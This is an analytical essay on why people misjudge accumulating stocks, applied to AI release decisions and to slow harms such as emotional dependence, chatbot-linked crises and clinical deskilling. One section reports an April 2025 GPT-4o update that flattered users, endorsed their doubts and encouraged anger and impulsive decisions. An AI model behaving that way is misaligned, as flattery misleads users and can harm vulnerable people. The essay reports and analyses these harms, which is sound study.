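The first two answers, minutes 4 and 11, only require finding the largest number in a row. The third only requires noticing that the store fills as long as more people enter than leave. That happens through minute 6. Equal numbers enter and leave in minute 7, and more people leave than enter from minute 8, so the store is fullest in minutes 6 and 7. It gains 12 people before the peak and loses 24 afterwards, so it is emptiest at the end of minute 12. These answers don't depend on how many people were in the store at the start.

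The original task uses a line graph to show the same kind of pattern over 30 minutes, with one line for people entering a store and one for people leaving. The store is fullest at minute 13, where the lines cross, and emptiest at the end. Cronin and colleagues gave the task to 173 graduate students in a course at MIT. All of them had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Of these students, 96% correctly found when the most people entered and 95% when the most left, but only 44% found when the store was fullest and 31% when it was emptiest.

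### The correlation heuristic

The most common mistake was to pick the moment when the stock was changing fastest. Of the 173 students, 29% thought the store was fullest at minute 8, when entries most exceeded exits, and 30% thought it was emptiest at minute 17, when exits most exceeded entries. Hardly any chose the minute with the most entries, so they understood that exits mattered too. They wrongly assumed that the stock peaks when net inflow peaks, although the store is still filling at that moment.

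Cronin and colleagues call this the *correlation heuristic*, the assumption that a stock rises and falls with its flow. They showed each of 282 other MIT students one of eight pairs of flows and asked them to draw the number of people in the store over time. Overall, 54% drew the right shape, with accuracy ranging from 83% when both flows were constant to 19% when the inflow followed an S-shaped curve. The shape exactly matched the inflow or the net flow in 71% of the wrong drawings.

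One of the eight patterns resembles a harm that is coming under control. The number of people entering the store falls steadily but never drops below the number leaving, so the store keeps filling, but more and more slowly. For this pattern, 44% of students drew the wrong shape. Some of them correctly showed a rise but drew it as a straight line, while a third of the wrong drawings, about 15% of all drawings for this pattern, showed the store emptying. In the opposite pattern, entries rise but stay below exits, so the store empties, yet about 18% of students drew it filling. The same heuristic can therefore make people complacent or alarmed. These percentages are rough because only about 35 students saw each pattern.

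The heuristic gives the right answer in one case, when net inflow grows exponentially, because the stock eventually grows at the same rate. This is also the case that matters most for a fast-growing product. If new cases of a harm double every six months and nobody recovers, the total also doubles every six months, so someone who confuses the two charts will still judge the growth rate correctly. The confusion starts to matter when growth slows. New cases level off or fall while the total keeps climbing, and people who have relied on the chart of new cases have had no reason to distrust it.

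### Simpler data, familiar settings and second chances

The MIT students might have understood accumulation perfectly well and failed for some duller reason, such as too much data or too little effort. Cronin and colleagues tested several of these explanations:

| Version of the task | Participants | Found when fullest | Found when emptiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 30-minute graph | 173 at MIT | 44% | 31% |
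| 12 minutes, line graph | 63 at MIT | 52% | 41% |
| 12 minutes, bar graph | 64 at MIT | 69% | 55% |
| 12 minutes, table | 78 at MIT | 54% | 45% |
| 12 minutes, text | 59 at MIT | 47% | 42% |
| Store, bathtub or two cars | 47 at Carnegie Mellon | 28% | 26% |
| Reward for a correct answer, first attempt | 32 at George Mason | 16% | 13% |
| After a practice question | 37 at George Mason | 27% | 38% |

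Cutting the data from 30 minutes to 12 helped little. The line-graph group did slightly better than the original students, but the difference was not statistically significant. Averages across the four displays were 56% and 46%, so simpler data may help somewhat, though about half the students still failed. Replacing the graph with a table or text did not improve results. Bars may be a little easier to read than lines, but the evidence is weak.

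A familiar setting made no clear difference either. The researchers kept the same graph but changed the story, asking some participants about the water in a bathtub and others about the distance between two cars. With only 13 to 18 people per story, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Three earlier studies by Cronin and Gonzalez, reported in *Understanding the building blocks of dynamic systems*, also found that neither familiarity nor motivation helped.

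As an incentive, the George Mason students could leave as soon as they got all four answers right, or after an hour otherwise. They did no better on their first attempt than a group without this incentive. The experimenter told them which answers were wrong, and many reacted with disbelief. On the second attempt, only about 15% of those who had been wrong about the fullest minute corrected themselves. By the sixth attempt, over 80% of the group had answered each question correctly, but some students never did. Even the later correct answers are weak evidence of understanding, because a student who learns only that minute 8 is wrong can try another minute.

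In the practice question, ten people enter an empty store and five leave every minute for five minutes, and students write down how many are inside each minute. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Nearly half the students got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, which is the change each minute rather than the number in the store. None of the students who got it wrong could then tell from a simple five-minute graph when a store was fullest, compared with about half of those who got it right.

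### Bathtubs and carbon dioxide

The department store task grew out of an earlier one. In 2000 Linda Booth Sweeney and Sterman showed MIT graduate students a picture of a bathtub with graphs of the water flowing in and out, and asked them to sketch the amount of water in the tub. Gonzalez and Dutt report in *Learning to Control a Dynamic Task* that only 36% answered correctly, although the flows followed straight lines.

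Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) then studied how people reason about a stock of public importance, the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Burning fuel adds carbon dioxide, and plants and oceans absorb it. At the time, greenhouse gas emissions were about double the rate of removal, so concentrations would have kept rising even if emissions had fallen by a third. In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, they gave highly educated adults a graph in which the concentration of carbon dioxide rises and then levels off by 2100, and asked them to draw emissions and removals that would produce it. Emissions must equal removals once the concentration levels off. Most people instead drew emissions that rose and levelled off just as the concentration did, well above removals. With that gap, the concentration would keep rising, as the water in a bathtub does when the tap runs faster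 than the drain.

The study links this mistake to public complacency about the climate. People who believe that concentrations level off as soon as emissions do will underestimate how far and how early emissions have to fall. The drawings cannot show whether correcting the mistake would make anyone more willing to act.

### The dispute over task format

Nearly everyone knows that a bath overflows if the tap runs faster than the drain, which is a reason to doubt the results. People may understand accumulation and have trouble only with graphs and columns of figures. Fischer and Degen tested this in *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*, with 277 students and members of the public in Germany.

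Participants answered correctly 86% of the time when the questions were in words, with few or no numbers. One question describes a bath with a leaky drain that has been filling for ten minutes. The water has reached the right level, and the participant must choose whether to open the tap further, leave it alone or close it a little. On this question, 98% of participants correctly chose to close it a little. The share who answered correctly was 90% for a question about money in a piggy bank and 70% for one about carbon dioxide.

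Participants also had trouble with drawing itself. On a question about a playground, most could say that the number of children stays constant when as many arrive as leave. But only 35% could draw this, and 22% drew two parallel lines with a gap between them, apparently because they took "equal" to mean that the lines move alike. Sterman and Booth Sweeney's participants drew a similar picture, with emissions as a level line above removals. Some of them may have known the right answer and drawn it badly, so the carbon dioxide study probably overstates how many people misunderstand the principle.

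Missing information accounts for more of the failure. When Fischer and Degen added the number of people in the store at the start to the text version of the department store task, the share of correct answers rose from 40% to 80%. Only 30 people took this version, but the result fits the earlier data. About half of the wrong answers to Cronin and colleagues' text version were "Can't be determined", presumably from students who thought they needed a starting number. This mistake is milder than believing that a store is fullest when it is filling fastest.

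The objection has limits. A person who guessed would get the bathtub question right a third of the time, and nobody had to find a turning point in flows that changed from minute to minute. Fischer and Degen reply that the verbal questions have the same structure as the old ones, with one stock, one inflow and one outflow. This is true, but the verbal questions measure whether people know the principle, not whether they use it when given data, as the department store task does. The George Mason practice question also counts against the objection, because nearly half the students got it wrong even though it gave the starting number and used constant flows. Fischer and Degen expected people to stop copying the pattern if the graph showed an inflow falling while the stock rose, but this hint did not help. About 16% answered correctly with it and 17% without it.

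Later work confirms the poor scores and rules out one explanation, that people misjudge the areas between the lines. In *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017) first asked 957 people recruited online which of two such areas was larger, since comparing them shows when the store is emptiest. They were right about 98% of the time. They also read the flows well, at 96% and 93%, yet only 18% found when the store was fullest and 13% when it was emptiest. People who judged the areas better did no better on the questions about the store. Participants were paid 50 cents, so some may have made little effort, but careless participants are unlikely to have read the flows so accurately.

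Several studies have improved the scores by changing how people approach the problem. Aşık and Doğança Küçük (2021), in *Metacognition in action as a possible explanation for stock-flow failure*, describe one in which an exercise that encouraged analytical thinking raised the share of correct answers among people recruited online. In another study they describe, participants did better when prompts and question wording directed them to the system as a whole. *Does Modification of Representation Format Affect Stock–Flow Thinking?* reports gains from pictures that show each flow as an amount added or removed per unit of time. Aşık and Doğança Küçük also had 40 university students of mathematics education think aloud as they worked, and found them weaker at checking their answers than at reading the problem.

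Most educated people know the principle of accumulation and can apply it to a short question in plain words, but many fail to use it when they read a chart or a table. It is therefore too strong to say that they do not understand accumulation. Their difficulty with charts and tables still matters for decisions about AI, since companies and regulators follow harms largely through them.

### When new cases fall

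Suppose 5,000 people suffer from some harm related to a chatbot (the numbers here are invented). The company changes the product, and new cases then fall from 1,000 a month to 600, while 300 people recover each month.

| Month | New cases | Recoveries | People affected at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 5,700 |
| 2 | 900 | 300 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 800 | 300 | 6,800 |
| 4 | 700 | 300 | 7,200 |
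| 5 | 600 | 300 | 7,500 |

Over these five months, the number of people affected has grown by half, even though new cases have fallen by 40% and a chart of them looks like a success. If new cases keep falling by 100 a month, the number affected will stop growing only in month 8, at 7,800, when new cases equal recoveries. The change to the product may still have helped, since 8,500 people would have been affected by month 5 if new cases had stayed at 1,000 a month. But a company that expanded again because new cases were falling would be adding users while more people than ever were suffering from the harm.

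The fixed number of recoveries is a simplification. If 6% of those affected recovered each month, recoveries would rise with the number affected. The number affected would grow less, reaching about 7,160 by month 5 and peaking a month later, but new cases would still fall the whole time it was growing.

People also have trouble with a falling inflow when they control the stock themselves. Gonzalez and Dutt asked participants to hold the water in a simulated tank at 4 gallons for 100 turns. The inflow either rose steadily from about 2 gallons a turn to 10 or fell from 10 to 2, with the same total in both cases. The level averaged 4.3 gallons with the rising inflow and 5.9 with the falling one. The trend may not fully explain this difference, because participants with the falling inflow faced the heaviest flow at the start, before they had learned the task. Both groups brought the level closer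 to the target with practice.

Most people would probably get the chatbot example right if asked directly whether the number affected was rising, just as most of Fischer and Degen's participants knew that carbon dioxide keeps building up after a cut in emissions. The greater danger is that nobody asks, because a falling line seems to need no explanation. A monthly report could prevent this by stating that more people were harmed than recovered, but the company would have to count recoveries, and users who complain when a harm begins have little reason to write again when it ends.

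## Whether experience, expertise and better information remove the errors

Most players in these experiments faced the task for the first time and without advice. A company that releases AI systems makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, employs specialists and can pay for data. If any of these advantages removed the errors, the laboratory results would be a poor guide to how AI companies and regulators behave.

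### Practice

Paich and Sterman (1992), in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, tested whether practice helps with a problem that resembles a product release. In a computer simulation, 122 MIT students, most of them from the business school, each launched a new product and managed it for ten simulated years, setting a price and a target for production capacity every quarter. New capacity took a year on average to arrive. Recent buyers told other people about the product, so sales grew quickly until most potential customers had one, then fell to the level of replacement purchases. Students who had built enough capacity to meet peak demand were left with idle factories when sales fell.

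Every student was to play five markets that differed only in the strength of word of mouth and how often customers replaced the product. Strong word of mouth makes the boom faster and higher, and a durable product makes the fall deeper. Conditions for learning were very good. The students did the task as homework over ten days, took as long as they liked over each decision, saw full results after every quarter and earned bonus points for profit.

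For comparison, Paich and Sterman simulated a deliberately naive rule that projected recent growth forward, made no allowance for saturation and set the price at a fixed markup over cost. The students averaged under 24% of the rule's profit. They improved from 13% in their first market to 63% in their fifth, but even then only 17% of them beat the rule. In one typical first game, a student's capacity peaked at 3.7 million units just as orders reached their lowest point, and losses reached $475 million.

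In the easiest market the students averaged a profit of $605 million, against $922 million for the rule. In the hardest they lost $121 million while the rule made $229 million. Paich and Sterman found no sign that the students closed this gap with practice, as they should have if they were learning how such markets work. Profits varied so much between students that the test could have missed a modest improvement.

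The students learned instead to rely on their memory of earlier markets. Between the first market and the fifth, the weight they gave to current demand fell from 0.49 to 0.32, while the level of sales they seemed to expect in advance tripled. They built early to roughly the size earlier markets had reached and paid less attention to what customers were ordering. One student went straight to a capacity of about 2 million units and held it there through quarter 30, although orders passed 5 million. This strategy raised profits because all five markets had the same number of potential customers. A company that planned an AI release from its memory of the last one could not be sure that the two markets were the same size.

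Fu and Gonzalez (2006), in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, got a more encouraging result. Twenty people at Carnegie Mellon each played the beer game 20 times as the distributor, making 1,040 ordering decisions. Their average cost fell from $372 in the first game to $153 in the eleventh and $91 in the last. Surplus stock peaked at about 30 cases in the first game and stayed below 5 in the last. Half the players thought aloud during the first, eleventh and last games. By the last game, they mentioned the supply line three times as often as in the first, and they had begun to plan ahead, which they had hardly done in the first game.

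Average results improved with practice in both studies, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. The main difference is how much the players' decisions changed the problem. In the beer game study, a computer played the other three roles and simply passed customer demand along, so a distributor who over-ordered did not affect demand. In the market study, low prices and rapid expansion brought in customers sooner, which made the boom steeper and the bust worse. The beer players also had four times as many rounds, and demand followed the same pattern in every game, shifting by no more than two weeks. Some of their planning was probably memory of that pattern. Attention to the supply line would help with any pattern, but Fu and Gonzalez did not test their players on a new one.

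Practice can therefore teach people to account for a supply line if the system stays the same and they complete many rounds. A company releasing AI systems changes exposure through its own decisions, and each system differs from the last. It also gets few rounds, since 20 consecutive rounds would take 30 years with the 18-month total lag used in the earlier example.

### Learning when results arrive late

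The players in both studies knew which product or order they were dealing with. Outside the laboratory, people first have to work out which past decision caused a delayed result. *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2009) studies this problem with four simulated learners. *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback* describes an early version of the model, using the example of a plant manager who divides workers' time between production, maintenance and process improvement. Time spent on production yields output almost at once, maintenance takes longer to have an effect, and process improvement takes longest. One division of time is best, and there are no inferior local optima where a learner could get stuck.

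The simplest of the four learners does more of whatever preceded good results. A second tries small changes and keeps those that help, and a third looks for activities that rise and fall with output. The most sophisticated knows the form of the relation between effort and output and estimates its details by regression. All four reliably found the best division of effort when they assumed the correct delay lengths. When they assumed the wrong lengths, learning slowed greatly, and in many cases the learner wandered or settled on a poor division. A learner could also come to treat a poor result as the best possible.

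Each learner attributes today's output to what it did a fixed time ago. If that delay is wrong, it attributes the output to the wrong decision, and better statistics cannot correct the mismatch. Suppose a company widens access to a system in January and improves its safety filter in October. The wider access causes a harm that takes 12 months to appear, but the company believes such harms take three. When reports rise the next January, the company looks back three months, blames the new filter, and may remove it.

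Repenning and Sterman found something similar at a manufacturing company. Managers who pressed for more output got it at once, because workers took time from maintenance and improvement. Breakdowns came later. The managers concluded that pressure worked and that the workers were lazy, so experience had strengthened a false belief. This is a case study, but unlike most of the experiments, it concerns real managers in their own jobs.

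Delay does not always prevent learning. In *Causal Learning With Delays Up to 21 Hours*, a 16-day study, people learned the relation between a cause and its effect about equally well whether the delay was 0, 3, 9 or 21 hours. Learning seems to be harder when one choice has both early and late results. In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* (Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich, 2026), people received some information about the rewards from a choice immediately and the rest later. All the rewards came at the end of the study, so impatience was no reason to favour the early information. People still gave it too much weight, and the bias grew during the experiment. The bias also appeared when they learned from other people's choices. An AI release likewise produces usage and revenue figures within days and information about slow harms much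 later.

Rahmandad and Gary (2023), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, tested whether delays also change which strategy people choose. Their players ran a simulated service firm. An early account of the first experiment, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, describes 249 people recruited online who had passed a strict test of attention and understanding. These players set pay and the organisation of work over four practice rounds of 24 quarters each, then chose a final strategy. Low pay and simple jobs brought quick profits, while high pay and skilled teamwork were 50% more profitable in the long run but had costs that came first.

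Longer delays moved players' final choices towards low pay and simple jobs, and lowered their performance. The effect was statistically clear, but the length of the delay, the randomness of the results and the players' backgrounds together explained at most 7% of the variation in choices and performance. Delay is therefore a poor predictor of what any single decision-maker will do.

Experienced managers were drawn to quick returns as well. Rahmandad and Gary also found that managers held more firmly to their prior beliefs, and did worse than other participants when those beliefs did not fit the task. Holding firmly to a belief should do little harm when the belief is right. But someone who has released several AI systems without seeing a late harm will be confident that releases are safe, even if the harms from those systems have not had time to appear.

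### Professionals

The fishery professionals in Moxnes's experiment overinvested in boats despite knowing the trade. Logistics managers, whose work is much closer to the beer game, did somewhat better. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) ran the game with 44 business students and, less formally, with 16 members of a logistics association. They told everyone that weekly customer demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8, so not knowing the demand distribution could not explain poor ordering. Under these conditions, the best policy makes orders no more variable at the factory than at the retailer.

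Among the students, the variance of orders rose at 82% of the steps up the chain. All 44 gave less weight to beer on the way than to beer in stock. They cut their orders by an average of 0.24 cases for each extra case in stock, but by only 0.03 for each extra case on the way. So they counted about an eighth of the supply line, less than the third Sterman found, although the two estimates come from different formulas.

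Fifteen of the 16 professionals also underweighted the supply line. But their orders were much steadier, with the factory's order variance 2.3 times the retailer's, compared with 5.4 times among the students. Many of the professionals already knew the game, and there were only four teams, so the comparison is weak. The professionals also reacted less to their own stock, cutting orders by 0.18 cases for each extra case in stock. Reacting less steadies a system with delays even when the person controlling it ignores the supply line, so the professionals may have learned to react less without learning to account for orders that had not yet arrived.

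Medical students can be used to test whether people judge accumulation better in their own field, because doctors have to judge, for example, whether a patient who cannot drink is gaining or losing fluid. Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter (2010), in *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure*, gave the department store graph to 180 medical students and 180 undergraduates without medical education. Each person saw the graph with one of six stories. The table shows how many correctly found when the stock was highest.

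| Story | Medical students | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| Body fluids | 33% | 3% |
| Bone tissue | 14% | 13% |
| Blood glucose | 6% | 0% |
| Body temperature | 7% | 3% |
| Body weight | 47% | 30% |
| People in a store | 69% | 27% |
| All six | 29% | 13% |

The medical students did better overall, but they did best on the story about the store, where medical knowledge is useless. Among the four medical stories, they had a clear advantage only on the one about fluids. This suggests that they were better at puzzles or tried harder, not that medicine had taught them about accumulation. Students with more years of training did no better than those with fewer.

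The study is weak evidence about practising doctors, because the medical students had an average of only a year and a half of training. They also answered online, while the undergraduates answered on paper. Some of the stories are doubtful too. The glucose story treats glucagon and insulin as the inflow and outflow, but these hormones regulate the movement of glucose and are not amounts of it. A student who knew this might reasonably have hesitated. The fluids story doesn't have this problem, and two-thirds of the medical students still got it wrong.

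### More data and better explanations

In a second experiment with another 44 students, Croson and Donohue displayed the stock and backlog of all four players on every screen. The variance of orders fell by 52% for distributors and 37% for factories, but by only 6% for retailers and 9% for wholesalers. Players near the top of the chain could now see a shortage building below them and prepare for it. But the display hardly changed how players treated the orders they had already placed, and 42 of the 44 still gave too little weight to their own supply line.

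Extra information can also make people perform worse at first. In a second experiment by Fu and Gonzalez, 20 new players saw only four items: the orders reaching them, their own stock, their supply line and the orders reaching the retailer. Their first game cost an average of $218, compared with $372 for players who had the full screen. By about the tenth game, the two groups' costs were about the same, so removing distractions matters most for people who get only a few attempts.

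Explaining how a task works may help people more than reporting results to them. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid (1993) had people manage simulated software projects with different kinds of help. Outcome feedback is information about results. Cognitive feedback explains how the parts of the task affect one another and how the manager's decisions relate to them. Feedforward is guidance given before the decision. People with cognitive feedback did best, followed by those with feedforward, and people with outcome feedback did poorly. A dashboard of incident reports is outcome feedback, so the study suggests a company would gain more from a chart that linked this month's reports to the releases that probably caused them.

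### Language models in the same tasks

AI companies and agencies may ask language models for advice on these decisions, so it matters whether the models make the same errors as people. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had models play all four roles in the beer game and compared them with more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. Older models incurred about twice the students' costs. Newer models that reason before answering incurred much lower costs than the students, 33% lower for GPT-5 mini and 77% lower for Qwen-3 4B.

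Over 30 games with identical conditions, GPT-5 mini's total cost averaged 3,927 but once reached 8,644. Long and colleagues attribute this instability partly to familiar errors, overreacting to backlogs and neglecting goods on order. Taking the most common of 100 answers for each order did not help, which suggests a faulty policy and not just random variation. A hard limit on spending cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, because a model that had run out of stock could no longer place an enormous order. Further training that rewarded low costs across the whole chain also helped.

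Models can also produce large swings in orders while accounting for goods in transit. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), three types of agent amplified variation in demand up the supply chain, and the variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand. The agents mentioned goods in transit in their stated reasons, but they let stock run down and then reordered in large lots, even though placing an order cost nothing.

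Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested four more recent models on a problem closer to regulation, in which a warning arrives before a harm that may never happen. The models managed a simulated supply chain that received overseas goods through a port. On day 11 they learned of a 50% chance that the port would close for three days from day 17, and on day 15 an update raised this to 70% or lowered it to 30%. Joo and colleagues compared the models with two ordering rules. One was a standard rule that orders up to a fixed target, plus extra stock in proportion to the expected loss, and the other was based on the behaviour of Sterman's players.

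| Who places the orders | Cost with no warning and no closure | Extra orders after a warning that rises to 70% (standard rule = 1) | Change in average cost from having warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 593 | 1 | −2 |
| Human-like rule | 1,284 | 0.6 | −6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 0.9 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 1.8 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 3.3 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 2.4 | +169 |

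All four models beat the human-like rule in normal conditions, but none beat the standard rule. Three overreacted to the warning. They stocked up even at the retailer and the wholesaler, which the port does not supply directly, and so drew goods away from the importer that needed them. They placed most of the extra orders during the first, 50% warning and could not cancel them when the outlook improved. The warnings did not measurably help any model, even when the port closed.

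The increases in cost for the two GPT models could be chance, since the test used only ten sequences of customer demand. The models also ran at a low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have helped. The human-like rule had its response to warnings built in, so the table does not show that real people would have reacted more calmly. Still, recent models do not reliably avoid overshoot, and their mistakes after a warning resemble the overcorrection predicted for regulators. Nobody in these studies asked a model how fast to release an AI system. On this evidence, a company would be safer using a model to help build an explicit calculation than asking it directly how fast to expand.

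### What an AI company or agency would need

The second premise is too strong if it means that nothing removes the error. A simple formula beat most of Paich and Sterman's students, and another beat all four models in the typhoon study. A company can write down such a formula, hire statisticians to estimate its terms and take weeks over a decision. None of these experiments tested an organisation that did so, but they show that experienced staff and plenty of data are not enough to remove the error.

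The first requirement is to count committed harm and use the count to limit expansion. Suppose a company adds a million users a month, and one new user in 5,000 will suffer a certain harm 12 months after starting (the numbers are invented). After a year it has 12 million users, no reported cases and 2,400 cases on the way. If it had decided in advance to accept no more than 1,000, it would have stopped adding users after five months. Displaying the count without enforcing a limit might achieve little, since the players in Sterman's capital-investment game had the supply line on the screen throughout and many seemed to ignore it. A binding limit would work like the spending cap that steadied the language models.

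The company will seldom know the rate of harm or the delay so precisely, but it can calculate the count for a range of rates. It should avoid settling on one guess about the delay and interpreting every later result by it, because the simulated learners went wrong that way. If reports could reflect a release from three months ago or one from twelve months ago, the company has to examine both before it changes anything.

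Staff would also need practice on many complete cases, which real releases cannot supply in time. Sengupta, writing for Cambridge Judge Business School, notes that an airline would not move an excellent 737 pilot to a 777 without training, whereas businesses assume that a manager's success will carry over to a larger, more complicated job. Simulated releases could provide this practice, but they would have to vary the delay, the growth rate and the type of harm, or staff would memorise the answer, as Paich and Sterman's students did.

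Finally, the person who decides on expansion must be able to give up a quick return. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's user numbers still has a reason to expand when a forecast shows harm next year. A public agency faces less of that pressure, and it can learn from the releases of every company it oversees, so it may complete more rounds than any one of them. But it depends on those companies for much of the data, and it can learn from a release only if someone follows the users long enough for the late harms to appear.

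## AI harms that appear long after release

Following users for a year or more is worth the expense only if AI causes harms that take that long to appear. The argument's third premise assumes that it does, and that releasing AI therefore resembles the systems in the experiments. We can test this premise on six cases, one in which the harm appeared within days and five that people have described as slow. For each case, the test depends on how much time passed between release, first report, first measurement and response, whether the harm accumulates, and whether AI caused it.

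### A flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

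The latency was close to zero, because a user could encounter the flattery in the first answer. OpenAI took about three days to detect the fault and about two to respond, but the rollout had reached all its users before OpenAI detected the fault.

OpenAI had also tried the update on a small group of users before launch, and they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and launched based on the users' reactions. Users' approval in the first few days is a poor way to detect whether a model pleases people too much. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which OpenAI believes helped cause the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

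The link to AI is firm because the flattery began with one version of GPT-4o and stopped when that version was withdrawn. Nobody has published a count of the people harmed in the few days it was available. But GPT-4o had been in use since May 2024, and plaintiffs later blamed the same tendency to flatter for harm that developed much more slowly.

### Emotional dependence and mental-health crises

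ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and in November the Associated Press reported seven more suits over suicides and delusions. The plaintiffs allege that the company released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings about its flattery. Florida became the first state to sue in June 2026, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and eight more followed on 14 October. By December, one San Francisco judge was handling 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

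These are allegations, and their number overstates how much independent evidence there is. The eight states share lawyers, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports long identical passages in the complaints. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the state complaints may predate that version, but the watchdog Common Sense Media says some of the version's protections do not work as intended.

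The suits also show how hard it is to date the start of such a harm. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published in December 2026, a father in Lebanon blames ChatGPT for the death of his 15-year-old son. According to The San Francisco Focal, the boy began using it in 2023, partly for schoolwork, and died in April 2026. The harm took about three years to appear if dependence built up gradually from first use, but perhaps only weeks or months if the danger lay in the kind of conversation that the family blames.

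OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these shares equal 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that because such events are rare, a small change in method can alter the estimates considerably.

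The figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. In the US government's annual survey on drug use and health, about 5% of adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product with 800 million users will have many suicidal users. The yearly total is also unknown. With 1.2 million people showing signs of suicidal planning each week, it could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, to about 62 million, if each person shows signs in only one week. OpenAI would have to follow individuals over time to know the actual total and whether it is growing.

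OpenAI estimated that its latest model gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its guidelines on these subjects. The estimate measures the model's answers, not how users fared afterwards. After launching GPT-5 in August 2025, the company had already said it needed to improve safeguards in long conversations, and it has since called recognising risk that becomes clear only over time a difficult, long-term challenge.

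Controlled trials can separate a chatbot's effects from problems its users already had, but the trials so far have been short. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) describes a five-week trial from the summer of 2024. In it, 89 people used a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for purposes such as talking through personal struggles and managing stress, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. The first group grew more attached to the chatbot, but neither group reported greater dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. That trial found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

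*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that in a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, emotional dependence on a chatbot varied with the type of conversation and with whether people typed or spoke. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or found it more appealing, became more dependent. Averages can hide such differences, so finding no effect across a whole group does not rule out harm to a few people in it.

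Two studies have followed people for about a year. In one, Suh and colleagues went back to 114 participants in the five-week trial and asked about problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of life. People with stronger motives for using AI in 2024, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, reported more problematic use in 2025. Using AI to manage feelings explained much more of this link than using it often. But the researchers measured problematic use only in 2025, so they cannot say whether it had risen or whether AI had caused it.

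Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and continued heavy use was linked to lower well-being, mainly because those people spent less time with others in person. The effect was tiny, with users one standard deviation above average in early use scoring about 0.03 standard deviations lower in later well-being by this route. Early use had no direct link to later well-being. Because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time, causation may also run the other way, with unhappy people withdrawing from company and turning to the chatbot.

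The short trials establish causes but could miss a harm that takes a year to appear, and the year-long studies that could detect it cannot establish its cause. In some experiments, talking to an AI companion also relieved loneliness temporarily. The evidence for a slow, widespread harm is therefore weak, and the evidence for rare crises consists mostly of individual cases. If dependence does build up, people who quit would offset some of it. A quarter of the people whom Zhang and colleagues reached again had stopped using Character.AI.

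### Loss of skill

During colonoscopies, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors' own ability to find adenomas changed after these tools were introduced. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced the tools in late 2021. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI.

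The drop is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The doctors also became busier, as the total number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and hurried doctors may find less. The study therefore gives reason to suspect loss of skill among experts but does not prove it.

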